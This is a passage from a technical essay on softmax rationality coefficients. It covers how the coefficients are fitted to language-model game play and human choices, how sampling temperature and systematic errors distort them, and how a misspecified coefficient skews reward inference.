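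Jia and colleagues report τ as the measure of strategic reasoning and use γ to absorb the effects of the situation. If this worked, τ should be fairly stable. The table gives τ for four models in five of the games.

| Model | Competitive game | Same, high stakes | Same, low stakes | Cooperation game | Mixed-motive game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 4.74 | 4.31 | 3.13 | 2.80 | 0.14 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.08 | 1.20 | 0.23 | 3.55 | 2.72 |
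| GPT-4o | 1.54 | 1.94 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 1.43 | 0.00 | 3.43 | 1.13 | 1.36 |

Jia and colleagues conclude that performance depends heavily on the game and that no model leads in every game. OpenAI's o1 is far ahead of DeepSeek-R1 in the competitive games but far behind it in the mixed-motive one. Granite's score goes from 0.00 to 3.43 when only the stakes change. Prompting Claude 3 Opus to reason step by step raised its score from 1.13 to 4.26 in the competitive game but lowered it from 3.39 to 0.27 in the cooperation game.

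Some of this variation probably comes from the method. Thirty plays is a small sample, and in a symmetric two-action game it gives only one frequency, which many combinations of γ and τ can reproduce. A low τ can also reflect different goals. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mixed-motive game, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. A model that always cooperated because it valued the joint outcome would get a τ of zero, the same as a model that chose at random, because the formula counts only the player's own payoff.

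*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) fitted β to data from 1,855 games among seven language models. The paper corrects an earlier version that had presented β as a measure of strategic sophistication. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun checked the original transcripts, they found that a limit on answer length had cut some models off before they answered, and that the software had then filled in a fixed action without warning.

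This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's moves and 86% of GPT-5-mini's in a bluffing game called Strategic Claim. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the software recorded every empty answer as a defection, and 78% of Kimi K2's answers were empty. The earlier version had given Kimi K2 a β of 1.10 in that game and described its defections as strategically timed. Pechon-Elkins and Chun withdrew both claims. Fitting the softmax formula cannot reveal an error like this, because a β fitted to the software's default action looks just like one fitted to a model's choices.

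In Strategic Claim, each player gets a secret number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. The higher claim earns points, but a player whose bluff is challenged loses points. The table covers the five models that gave enough real answers. The rating is based on wins and losses against the other models, and the bluff rate is for secret numbers of 3 or less. The last two columns show the geometric mean probability that two prediction methods gave to each model's actual decisions about whether to bluff, in games held back from the fitting. One method uses only the model's overall bluff rate, and the other uses softmax with a fitted β.

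| Model | β | Rating | Bluff rate | Prediction from bluff rate | Prediction from softmax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 1562 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 1507 | 63% | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 1488 | 71% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 1426 | 29% | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 1517 | 11% | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Claude Haiku has the lowest β of the five models but the highest rating. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, but if β is a scale of rationality, there needs to be some explanation of why the most successful player ranks last.

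When Pechon-Elkins and Chun fitted β only to the decision whether to bluff, it fell to zero for almost all the models, so softmax predicted that decision hardly better than a coin toss. The bluff rate alone predicted every model's choices better, although it takes no account of payoffs. The β values in the table come from the choice among all six possible claims. GPT-4o-mini has the highest β in the table and was also very predictable, claiming honestly 89% of the time. But its honesty did not follow the payoffs in the formula, so β could not represent it. Claude Haiku bluffed 50% of the time with a 1, 82% with a 2 and 88% with a 3, although a player with a low number has the most to gain from bluffing.

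Those payoffs were also partly wrong, because the formula used to estimate β still had the payoffs from the paper's earlier description of the game, which differed from the ones the models played for. Pechon-Elkins and Chun disclose this and say that β measures only how sharply a model's choices respond to a fixed formula. In their simulations, the method recovers β accurately when the players follow softmax with those utilities, so collecting more games would not solve the problem.

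In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best-fitting β was zero for all six models with usable data. A β of zero normally means random choice, but these models cooperated between 85% and 99.5% of the time. Defection was the better action under the formula in most rounds, so the models were consistently choosing the worse one, and the method did not allow a β below zero. An analyst who compared the fitted values from the two games would conclude that GPT-4o-mini was fairly rational when bluffing and completely random in the prisoner's dilemma, although it cooperated almost every time.

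The wording of the instructions also matters. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun described Strategic Claim in formal terms instead of as a story, GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate rose from 8% to 67%, while Claude Haiku's stayed at 59%. The payoffs were the same under both descriptions, so a β fitted to GPT-4o-mini's play under one would not describe its play under the other. The new versions also dropped the word "bluff" and made the range of permitted claims more prominent, so the experiment does not show which change raised GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate.

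For these reasons, Pechon-Elkins and Chun call their estimates "payoff- and model-dependent summaries". They withdrew the earlier version's comparison with human values of β and do not make a new one.

### Sampling temperature

Language models have another source of randomness, which the user can adjust. A language model gives a score to each possible next token, a word or part of a word, and the software draws one at random using a softmax rule. If z(a) is the score of answer a and T is the sampling temperature, then

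P(a) is proportional to exp(z(a)/T)

Suppose a model answers with a single token, A or B, sampled at temperature T, and gives A a score 2 higher than B. If A's payoff is higher by 1, an analyst who knows the payoffs will fit β = 2/T.

| Sampling temperature | Share choosing A | Fitted β |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 1 |
| 1 | 88% | 2 |
| 0.5 | 98% | 4 |

Halving the sampling temperature doubles β, and β goes to infinity as the temperature approaches zero. The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and its scores for the two answers are the same in every row. With more options or several payoff gaps, the scaling is still exact if the scores are proportional to the payoffs.

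Jia and colleagues set the sampling temperature to 1 for every model, as did Pechon-Elkins and Chun. Even at the same temperature, one model's scores may be more spread out than another's for reasons unrelated to the game. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, halving the sampling temperature need not double β. The temperature affects every word of the reasoning, and by the end the text may leave little doubt about the answer.

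Pechon-Elkins and Chun tried to measure the effect by having Claude Haiku play ten games of Strategic Claim against itself at each of four sampling temperatures. The bluff rate was 57% at 0.3, 65% at 0.5, 50% at 0.7 and 55% at 1, each with a standard error of about 5 points. They consider the test too small to be conclusive. An effect would also be hard to detect at a bluff rate so close to 50%. If the choice came directly from the scores, lowering the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.3 would raise a rate of 55% only to about 67%. Pechon-Elkins and Chun conclude that separating β from the sampling temperature would require access to the scores.

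*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that adjusting language models' deployment settings can partly reproduce how widely human choices vary, but not the strategic process behind them. In its analysis, each model reasons a fixed number of steps that depends on the model's size. A β fitted only to the spread of choices could therefore be the same for people and language models even though they chose in different ways.

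## Random errors and systematic errors

The language models that cooperated in nearly every round of the repeated prisoner's dilemma were easy to predict, but their best-fitting β was zero, the value for random choice. The softmax rule treats every mistake as a random slip. It assumes that slips are independent given the state, so if we know which junction a driver has reached and what each turn is worth, knowing the driver's past mistakes doesn't help us predict the next one. It also assumes that mistakes that lose more value are rarer.

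A systematic error recurs in the same direction in the same situations. It violates the first assumption and often the second, since someone who doesn't know they are making a mistake has no reason to avoid it when the stakes are high. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, observe that most methods for learning from human feedback assume people are noisy but unbiased, and argue that this is too simple.

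### Two drivers with the same coefficient

Suppose two drivers pass the same ten junctions every day. Each junction offers two turns, and the better one is always worth 1 more than the other. The first driver takes the worse turn at random 30% of the time at every junction. The second takes the better turn at the same seven junctions every day and the worse turn at the other three. Both take the better turn 70% of the time, so the best-fitting β for both is log(7/3), or about 0.85.

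After watching the second driver for one day, an observer can predict every later turn. For the first driver, the observer's best strategy is to predict the correct turn every time, which is right 70% of the time. The fitted softmax rule gives the correct turn a probability of 70% at every junction for both drivers. That probability is exact for the first driver but wrong for the second at all ten junctions.

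| | Random slips | Fixed mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted β | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Same turn at a junction two days running | 58% | 100% |
| Same turn at a junction four days running | 25% | 100% |
| Right turns if the driver goes with the majority of 11 separate judgments | 92% | 70% |

The last row matters when deciding how to help each driver. The first driver can correct most mistakes by thinking again, but the second needs a better map because rethinking the route with the same map won't correct any of the errors.

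A driver who takes the worse turn at every junction is just as predictable, but has a best-fitting β of minus infinity, or 0 if the analyst doesn't allow negative values.

When the gaps differ, β also depends on which choices the systematic errors affect. Suppose a driver is always right on 70% of choices, where the gap is 3, and always wrong on the other 30%, where it is 0.1. The best-fitting β is about 1.6. If the two gaps are swapped, so that the driver is right on the 70% where the gap is 0.1 and wrong on the 30% where it is 3, β is about −1.05. The driver makes the same number of mistakes in both cases and is equally predictable.

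### The coefficient as a summary of all error

Someone could defend β by saying that it is meant to summarise the effect of everything a model leaves out, such as haste, forgetfulness or a bad map, and not to explain mistakes. On this view, giving the two drivers the same β is correct, because they do equally well.

This is a reasonable defence, and for some purposes a summary is enough. A β of 0.85 correctly predicts that each driver will average three wrong turns a day and lose 3 units of utility. A planner who only wants to know how many wrong turns to expect in a year doesn't need to know where they will happen.

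But the summary is only reliable for the mix of situations that produced it. If roadworks send the second driver past only the three misjudged junctions, every turn will be wrong, while the softmax rule still predicts 70% correct. On the original route, doubling every gap would raise the rule's prediction from 70% to 84%, but the second driver would stay at 70% because the mistakes come from a false belief about which turn is better. We therefore can't tell from β which choices will go wrong, whether a mistake will happen again, or whether higher stakes or more careful thought would help.

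### Choosing a policy instead of a trajectory

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives an example in which the softmax rule cannot adjust its predictions to a repeated mistake. A commuter can walk to work by route A, B or C. Route B is the shortest and has the highest reward, but the commuter takes route A four days in a row. The trajectory version of the softmax rule still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same confidence as on the first.

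They prove that this happens in general if the reward is known. Under the trajectory version, the probability of a history is a product with one factor for each choice and one for each change of state. To find the probability of today's action given the past, we divide the probability of the history including today's action by the probability of the history up to that point. All the earlier factors appear in both and cancel, leaving

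P(action today | everything so far) = π(action today | state today)

where π is the single noisy policy that the trajectory version implies. Changing β changes π, but the past still cancels. The four walks could only count as evidence about the reward, if the observer were unsure of it.

Laidlaw and Dragan's solution is to apply the softmax rule to whole policies. The commuter in effect draws one policy at the start and keeps it, with probability

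P(π) proportional to p₀(π) × exp(βJ(π))

Here J(π) is the policy's expected return and p₀ is a starting distribution over policies. Each observed action is now evidence about which policy the person has.

Suppose there are only two policies. One takes the main road on 90% of days, and the other takes the back road on 90% of days. The first earns more, so the formula gives it a probability of 95%. Before any observations, the predicted chance of a back-road trip is 14%. It rises to 36% after one back-road trip, 75% after two, and 90% after four.

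The starting distribution has its own coefficient, α, which controls how much a typical policy randomises. When α is low, most policies almost always repeat the same action in a given state. So this model has one number for how well people tend to do and another for how consistent they are, which β alone can't represent separately.

### Results from a cooking game

Laidlaw and Dragan tested the idea on recordings of people playing Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. There are too many policies to list, so they trained a neural network that turns a random list of 1,000 numbers into a policy, and rewarded it for producing policies that were good and varied. They then simulated 50,000 players from this network and trained a second network on the results to predict a player's next action from their earlier ones. They used no human data to train either network.

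They compared the predictions with real play in three kitchen layouts, in sessions of about three minutes. The ordinary softmax model was no more accurate than random guessing in any layout. The policy version did almost as well as a model trained on recordings of other people playing the same layouts. It learned to predict a player's repeated mistake in situations that came up several times in a session, while the ordinary model kept predicting the wrong action.

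The size of this difference may be overstated, because most of the players' recorded actions were "stay" actions, which do nothing, and a model can score well by predicting them often. Laidlaw and Dragan checked this by building a predictor that didn't use the reward. It scored nearly as well as their own model when the stay actions were included, but badly when they were removed. With those actions removed, the ordinary softmax model also did better, though still worse than the policy version.

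They also set β to 10 for both models instead of fitting it to the players, because lower values produced simulated players who scored almost nothing. A fitted β could not have done worse than random guessing on the same data, since β = 0 is random guessing. But fitting it would not have let the ordinary model learn from a player's earlier actions.

Laidlaw and Dragan also trained artificial partners to play alongside each model of a person. Partners trained with the policy version generally scored higher, but the test used a simulated human. Surprisingly, partners that could remember the human's earlier actions did about as well as those that could not.

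Both models assume that people are usually close to optimal, so they may fail for someone who plays very badly. Both also assume that the reward is known, as it is in Overcooked.

### How consistent people are

The policy version has an advantage only if people repeat their earlier choices. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* finds that people tend to repeat their last choice, even after accounting for how uncertain they are about the options, and that they make these repeat choices faster. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* reports that the average number of different action sequences people used fell from 16.9 in the first half of an experiment to 15.3 in the second. The drop is small, and some of it could come from people learning which sequences earn rewards.

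Other tasks show much less consistency. Wong and Cheng (2013), in *Predictable or Not*, had participants make the same type of risky decision repeatedly. One decision explained less than 2% of the variation in another when the choices involved gains, and less than 7% when they involved losses. Knowing a participant's earlier choices would barely have helped an observer predict later ones.

High consistency doesn't prove systematic error either. In *Sensitivity of reaction time to the magnitude of rewards reveals the cost-structure*, people saw each pair of options four times in a block and made the same choice all four times in 75% of cases. A softmax chooser who takes the better option 93% of the time would be just as consistent. To show a systematic error, a study has to find people repeating wrong choices.

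### Biases with a known form

Researchers sometimes know the direction of a bias and can include it in the model. Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020), in *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, asked people to build a tower of cups with a robot. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 points if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 points on average. Participants in the laboratory built the stable tower in 75% of trials. If utility is measured in points, the softmax rule with a positive β always gives the unstable tower the higher probability. The closest the rule can get to the participants' behaviour is at β = 0, where it predicts each tower half the time.

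A β of about −1.1 per point would fit the 75% but would also predict that people nearly always choose the worse option when the gap is large. In a separate driving study by Kwon and colleagues, people chose the better option in 93% of trials where the expected rewards were far apart.

The tower result doesn't by itself rule out a positive β. To some people, 105 points might be worth less than five times as much as 20 points, in which case the stable tower really is better for them. To rule this out, we need a pair of choices that no utility function can explain.

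One such pair produces the common ratio effect. In the first choice, a person can have 16 francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21 francs. In the second, the chances are a quarter as large: a 25% chance of 16 francs or a 20% chance of 21. Most people take the safer option in the first choice, and many switch to the riskier one in the second. Let u(x) be the utility of x francs, with u(0) = 0. The softmax log-odds in favour of the safer option are

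- first choice: β × (u(16) − 0.8u(21))
- second choice: β × (0.25u(16) − 0.2u(21))

The second log-odds are exactly a quarter of the first. If 80% of a person's first choices are safe, the first log-odds are 1.39, so the second must be 0.35, which means 59% safe choices. The two log-odds have the same sign for any utilities and any β, positive or negative, so a person who usually takes the safer option in the first choice must also usually take it in the second.

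Allowing a different positive β for each choice doesn't help. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, find that decision noise responds to the costs and benefits of effort, so people may well think less carefully about the second choice, where less is at stake. But a lower β can only move the share of safe choices towards 50%, not past it.

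Changing how probabilities enter the formula allows a switch. Kwon and colleagues use cumulative prospect theory, in which people treat small probabilities as larger than they are and large ones as smaller. With one common setting of their formula, an 80% chance counts as 61%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. If utility is the amount of money, the sure 16 francs is worth more than the gamble in the first choice, which is valued at 12.8, but the safer option is worth less than the riskier one in the second, at 4.7 compared with 5.5. Kwon and colleagues then apply the softmax rule to these distorted values. Their model predicted the tower builders' choices much better than the ordinary rule did, though they warn that its extra coefficients could lead to overfitting when data are scarce.

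β is still in this model, but it has a different job. It now describes only the noise that remains after the analyst has accounted for distorted probabilities.

### Present bias

A similar argument applies to choices about time. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, give the example of someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. With exponential discounting, each day of delay multiplies value by the same factor γ. Delaying both payments by 30 days multiplies the gap between their values by γ³⁰, which shrinks the gap but cannot reverse it, so no β reproduces this pattern either.

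Hyperbolic discounting does reproduce this reversal. If a payment d days away is worth 1/(1 + d) of its face value, $100 now is worth $100 and $110 tomorrow is worth $55, so the agent prefers the $100. When both payments are 30 days further away, they are worth $3.23 and $3.44, so the agent prefers the $110. Skalse and Abate note that only exponential discounting always avoids such reversals, and that applying any other kind to a sequence of decisions requires a further assumption about how people predict their own future choices.

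Evans and colleagues illustrate the effect of this assumption with two walkers. Alice wants to eat at a vegetarian café and takes the shortest route there, which passes a doughnut shop. She doesn't foresee that the doughnuts will tempt her when she is close, so she stops and eats there. Beth has similar preferences but foresees the temptation and takes a longer route. Alice's walk makes little sense as a plan to reach either place, since another doughnut shop was closer to where she started. Under Evans and colleagues' model, either her choices are extremely noisy or she fails to predict her own temptation. A model without present bias allows only the first explanation, so it would give her a low β. When the researchers asked 120 people to rate explanations for the two walks, people gave the highest ratings to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth.

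A person can reverse a plan without any randomness. *Reinforcement learning and inverse reinforcement learning with system 1 and system 2* models a dieter whose impulsive system favors a doughnut and whose deliberate system favors a kale smoothie, with a cost for overriding the impulse. The impulsive system discounts the future more heavily, so this cost is lower when the snack is for tomorrow. With the discount factors in the paper's simulations, 0.6 for the impulsive system and 0.99 for the deliberate one, a dieter whose cost coefficient is between 2 and 3.3 always eats the doughnut today and orders kale for tomorrow.

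### When noise looks like a bias

In the softmax calculation for the two lotteries, the share of safe choices fell from 80% to 59% for someone with no bias. An experimenter who only checked whether the share fell would report a common ratio effect. McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* that much of the earlier evidence is open to this objection. In an experiment with 900 participants, they used valuations instead of choices and found no systematic preference that would produce the effect.

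Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, reply that valuations are also biased when people's responses are noisy. They recommend a stricter test, which counts a common ratio effect only if the majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one. Of 143 earlier experiments, 78% appeared to support the effect by a looser standard, but only 41% pass the stricter test, and 7% show the opposite switch. In McGranaghan and colleagues' data, the two directions are equally common, at 10% each. Echenique and Tserenjigmid think this is partly because the size of the effect depends on the payoffs and probabilities the experimenter picks.

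Even the stricter test can mislead when it uses choices pooled from different people. Suppose 60% of a group have log-odds of 2 in favour of the safer option, and the other 40% have log-odds of −20. Together they take the safer option 53% of the time. If we divide everyone's log-odds by four, the share falls to 38%. The majority choice switches, even though every member follows the softmax rule without bias.

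Testing each person separately is therefore better. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues gave 115 students 18 pairs of lotteries and repeated each pair 11 times. They then applied the response-time test from *Time Will Tell*, which was conclusive in almost 90% of cases. They found that common ratio reversals were frequent, and that no form of noise could explain them if the students were maximising expected utility. This seems the strongest evidence that some of the effect is a systematic departure from expected utility. McGranaghan and colleagues are probably still right that noise accounts for some of what earlier studies reported.

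### Bias and variance in language models

Researchers can ask a language model the same question many times, which makes it easier to separate random errors from systematic ones. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on questions designed to reveal human cognitive biases and found answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of situations. These rates don't separate the two kinds of error, because a model answering at random would also sometimes give the biased answer.

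In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measured random and systematic errors separately. They collected at least 30 answers to each question and divided the error into bias, which is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance, which is how much the answers differ from each other. In the squared-error version, total error is the squared bias plus the variance.

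If each correct turn scores 1 and each wrong turn scores 0, both drivers have a total error of 0.30. The first driver's average score at each junction is 0.7, so the squared bias is 0.3² = 0.09 and the variance is 0.21, which is 70% of the error. The second driver never varies, so none of that driver's error is variance.

The first driver's mistakes are completely random, yet the method still counts 30% of the error as bias. For a softmax agent that always faces two options with the same gap, the variance share equals the share of correct choices. A variance share well below the share of correct choices is a sign of systematic errors.

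Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of error that came from variance. This was partly because harder questions take longer. But when the researchers compared answers to the same question, variance still made up a much larger share of the error in the longer answers, though accuracy was similar.

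They also averaged several answers from o4-mini to each science question. When they averaged up to 32 answers, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. Similarly, taking the majority of several judgments would help the first driver but not the second.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. As the models grew, the share of the remaining error due to variance fell on easy questions and tended to rise on the hardest ones, although the latter trend was noisy. A β fitted to accuracy alone would increase with model size on both sets of questions and would not show these opposite trends.

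## What a wrong coefficient does to inferred rewards

An observer who infers what people want from what they do has to assume a value of β, and the value is often wrong. Experiments find that a wrong β can lead to a worse policy. The error does no harm if the observer is free to scale the reward and one β applies to all the evidence. Only the product of β and reward affects choice, so an observer who assumes a β five times too high will then infer a reward five times too small, and the same policy maximises both. If either condition fails, a wrong β can change which policy looks best.

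### When the scale cannot adjust

Suppose a commuter's reward is a weighted sum of speed and scenery, with weights of 0.6 and 0.8, and the commuter's β is 1. When two roads differ only by one unit of speed, the commuter takes the faster one 65% of the time. When they differ only by one unit of scenery, the commuter takes the more scenic one 69% of the time. An observer who has seen many such choices and assumes a β of 5 infers weights of 0.12 and 0.16, which have the correct ratio.

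Now suppose the observer considers only weights of length 1, as Ghosal and colleagues do in their experiments. Virk and colleagues also fixed the length, but they left β free. If the length and β are both fixed, there may be no reward that fits. At a β of 5, any reward of length 1 implies that the commuter makes at least one of the two choices the same way 97% of the time or more, which is far from what the observer saw. The table shows the weights that fit best and what the observer concludes about a new road with two more units of speed and one less unit of scenery.

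| True β | Assumed β | Speed | Scenery | Inferred gain from the new road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.99 | −0.65 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

The observer who overestimates β concludes that the commuter hardly cares about speed and recommends against a road the commuter would prefer. The observer who underestimates β gets the weights slightly wrong but still makes the right recommendation, though they could make a mistake in a closer call. If the new road had only 1.2 more units of speed, it would be worse by 0.08, but this observer would think it better by 0.09.

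A prior over rewards is a softer restriction. It favours rewards of a certain size, and β determines how quickly the demonstrations override it. With many demonstrations, the prior matters less and the reward can take whatever scale fits, but with only a few, a wrong β can distort the inferred reward.

Assuming a single β when combining several kinds of feedback can also distort the relative weights in the inferred reward. Suppose the commuter cares equally about speed and scenery. The observer learns about speed by asking the commuter to compare finished routes, where the commuter's β is 2, and about scenery by watching the commuter drive, where it is 0.5. The log-odds per unit are 2 for speed and 0.5 for scenery. An observer who assumes the same β for both concludes that speed matters four times as much as scenery. Rescaling the reward doesn't fix this because the two weights are wrong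 by different factors.

β also affects what the observer learns next if the observer picks questions by how much information they should yield. Someone who expects careful demonstrations will keep asking for them, even if the person drives almost at random and would have answered a simple comparison correctly.

### Fitting the coefficient

Ghosal and colleagues tested these effects in a ten-by-ten grid of coloured squares, where an agent collects rewards on the way to a goal. The reward depends on a weight for each of four colours. Simulated people gave three kinds of feedback: they steered the agent themselves, chose between two routes, or watched the agent follow its planned route and decided when to stop it. The softmax rule applies to all three, and the options are actions, routes and stopping times, respectively.

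To estimate β, the researchers gave each simulated person four known rewards and collected five pieces of feedback on each. The observer then received five pieces of feedback on an unknown reward, worked out the probability of each of 1,000 candidate rewards and planned for their average. The researchers scored the plan by its regret, the share of the possible improvement over random behaviour that it missed.

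When the simulated people were much noisier than a β of 1 implies, the fitted value led to much lower regret than the default value of 1 and did about as well as the true value. When they were less noisy, the default made the inferred weights less accurate than the other two values did, but the resulting plans were hardly worse.

Ghosal and colleagues explain that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it because a mistake counts exponentially more against the true reward as the assumed β rises. Suppose someone chooses between two options whose rewards differ by 1 and picks the worse one. Under their true reward, that choice has a probability of 27% at β = 1 but only 0.7% at β = 5, so an observer who assumes a β of 5 would almost rule out the true reward after one mistake. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that a higher assumed β concentrates the observer's belief on fewer rewards,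 which makes the observer confident too soon.

They also state that if a person never makes mistakes, the true reward is a maximum-likelihood estimate for any finite β the observer assumes. This is too strong, since the proof leaves out the denominator of the softmax formula. In the example of speed and scenery, a perfect chooser always takes the faster road and always takes the prettier one. An observer who considers only weights of length 1 and assumes a β of 1 would infer equal weights, whatever the true ones were. But the asymmetry depends only on a weaker claim, which is true. The best of n options always has a probability of at least 1/n, so a perfect chooser's behaviour never counts heavily against the true reward.

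In a more recent experiment, slightly underestimating β also did less harm overall than overestimating it. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) present a method that learns a probability distribution over optimal action values and derives the reward from it. They chose four values of β, ranging from random to optimal behaviour in grid worlds, and trained the method with every combination of true and assumed value. They repeated this 30 times, with 1, 7 and 15 demonstrations, and measured how far the learner's probability of taking the best action differed from the demonstrator's. With few demonstrations, the method worked best when the assumed β was below the true one. Bajgar and colleagues suggest estimating β together with the action values in future work.

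### Fitting the coefficient to biased people

Ghosal and colleagues also simulated people with systematic biases. Some were short-sighted, some cared mostly about the most intense moment of a route, and some were too optimistic or pessimistic about chance events. All chose by softmax over distorted values, with a β of 1. The observer did not know about the biases and could only adjust β.

Fitting β reduced regret for the short-sighted people and for those who focused on intense moments, though often not to the level of an observer who knew the bias. For people with both biases, regret was 0.37 with the default β, 0.11 with the fitted one and 0.05 with the correct model. Fitting probably helps because a softmax model treats biased choices as noise, so the fitted β is low and the observer draws weaker conclusions from each mistake. For short-sighted people, assuming a β of 0.5 brought most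 of the same benefit, while assuming 5 made the results worse.

Fitting β didn't help with optimism. The best-fitting value varied more from one reward to another, so a value from the known rewards was a poor guide to the unknown one. For strongly optimistic or pessimistic people, no reward made the softmax rule fit well. By contrast, when short-sighted people discounted each later step by a factor of 0.1, the softmax rule described their behaviour closely and β was stable. The observer still did worse than one who knew the bias, because nearly all the candidate rewards fitted equally well.

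### Choosing which feedback to ask for

Ghosal and colleagues found that comparisons were more informative than demonstrations at low values of β, even when β was the same for both. Demonstrations were more informative only at high values, although they let the person choose from every possible route instead of two.

To see why, suppose a driver either likes the coast road and dislikes the inland road, or the reverse. The liked road is worth 1, the disliked one is worth −1, and eight other roads are worth 0 in either case. A trip on one of those eight tells the observer nothing about the driver's taste. If the driver can take any road, only 28% of trips are on the coast or inland road at β = 1, compared with 95% at β = 5. Asking the driver to compare those two roads gets an informative answer every time, but with a demonstration the observer doesn't have to know in advance which two roads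 to ask about.

When the observer could choose the type of feedback, it used β both to choose questions and to interpret the answers. Which use needed the correct β more depended on the direction of the error. In one test, the true values were 0.1 for demonstrations, 10 for comparisons and 1 for stops, and the default was 1 for all three. The correct β mattered most for choosing questions, because the default made comparisons look less useful than they were. In another test, the default was 10 and the true values were all between 0.1 and 1, and the correct β mattered more for interpreting the answers.

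Ghosal and colleagues then ran a small study with seven people. They deliberately made demonstrations difficult by running the game at six steps a second and having the agent keep sliding in its last direction if the player didn't press a key. Comparisons had no time limit. Fitting β improved the reward inferred from demonstrations, and helped even more when the observer could choose between demonstrations and comparisons. It made no significant difference for comparisons alone, which people answered almost perfectly. The fitted β for demonstrations therefore partly reflects the game's speed and controls.

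### When the whole model is wrong

Real people depart from the softmax rule in more ways than a wrong β can represent. For the standard behavioural models, Skalse and Abate derive necessary and sufficient conditions on how someone's behaviour can differ from the assumed model before the observer draws faulty conclusions about the reward.

Two rewards are equivalent here if the same policies are best under both. A model is robust to a certain kind of person if it can always fit that person's behaviour with some reward, and every reward that fits is equivalent to the true one. The Boltzmann model is robust to an unknown β when the size of the reward is unrestricted, because the observer infers a positive multiple of the true reward, apart from ambiguities that don't affect the best policy, such as potential shaping.

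The version of the softmax rule based on optimal action values passes for a much wider group of people. Suppose that in every state, a person's most frequent actions are exactly the best ones, and every other action has some positive probability. The observer can take the logarithm of each action's probability, divide by the assumed β and treat the result as its action value Q(s, a). The reward that produces these action values is

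R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)]

where γ is the discount factor, E is the average over the next state s′, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The best action under this reward is the one with the highest Q, which is the most frequent one, which is the one that was really best. So the observer finds the right policy, even if β varies from state to state or the person isn't a softmax agent at all.

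The daydreaming commuter takes the better of two roads 95% of the time, whatever the stakes, so the observer correctly infers which turn is better at every junction. But the log-odds are always 2.9, so an observer who assumes a β of 1 infers a reward gap of 2.9 at every junction, even if the real gap is 0.1 at one and 3 at another. If roadworks later force the commuter to take the wrong turn at one of those two junctions, the observer cannot tell which mistake would be worse. An inferred reward can therefore give the best policy in the observed environment and still fail in a new one.

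The driver who always takes the wrong turn at the same three junctions fails even the weaker test, because the most frequent turn there is not the best. Assuming the wrong discount factor can have the same result. A driver who barely considers the future may usually stop at a nearby shop when a better one is further on. An observer who assumes that the driver looks far ahead will conclude that the nearby shop is the favourite.

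### How far a small error can spread

Skalse and Abate argue that misspecification may be manageable if a mostly accurate model of behaviour leads to a mostly accurate reward, but may be practically insurmountable if a slight error in the model can lead to a large error in the reward. A low β makes such large errors easier to produce. If β is 0.01 and the main road is better by 2, the commuter takes it 50.5% of the time. A habit that lowers this to 49.5% makes the back road look better, even though the main road is substantially better.

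Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that the worst case is very bad. They measure the error in a model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's true choice probabilities and the assumed ones. When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, they show that for any model, any set of observed actions and any error above zero, there is a possible demonstrator who satisfies three conditions:

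- The demonstrator's choice probabilities differ from the model by less than that error in every state and for every reward.
- Each observed action is the demonstrator's single most likely action in its state.
- The squared distance between the inferred and true reward weights is more than half the largest squared distance possible.

In the example, an action is a number between 0 and 1, and the reward has one unknown weight. Low numbers are better when the weight is close to 0, and high numbers are better when it is close to 1. The observer sees a single action of 1 and infers a weight close to 1. But the true weight is close to 0, and the demonstrator has an odd, very strong preference for an extremely narrow range of actions around 1. If the range is narrow enough, this quirk barely affects the overall distribution of choices, so the assumed model is still nearly correct.

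Hong and colleagues regard this demonstrator as contrived, and they seem right. The quirk has to fall exactly on the observed actions, while almost identical actions remain unlikely. If the narrow range has little total probability, the demonstrator will also rarely choose an action in it, even though the observed action has the highest probability density.

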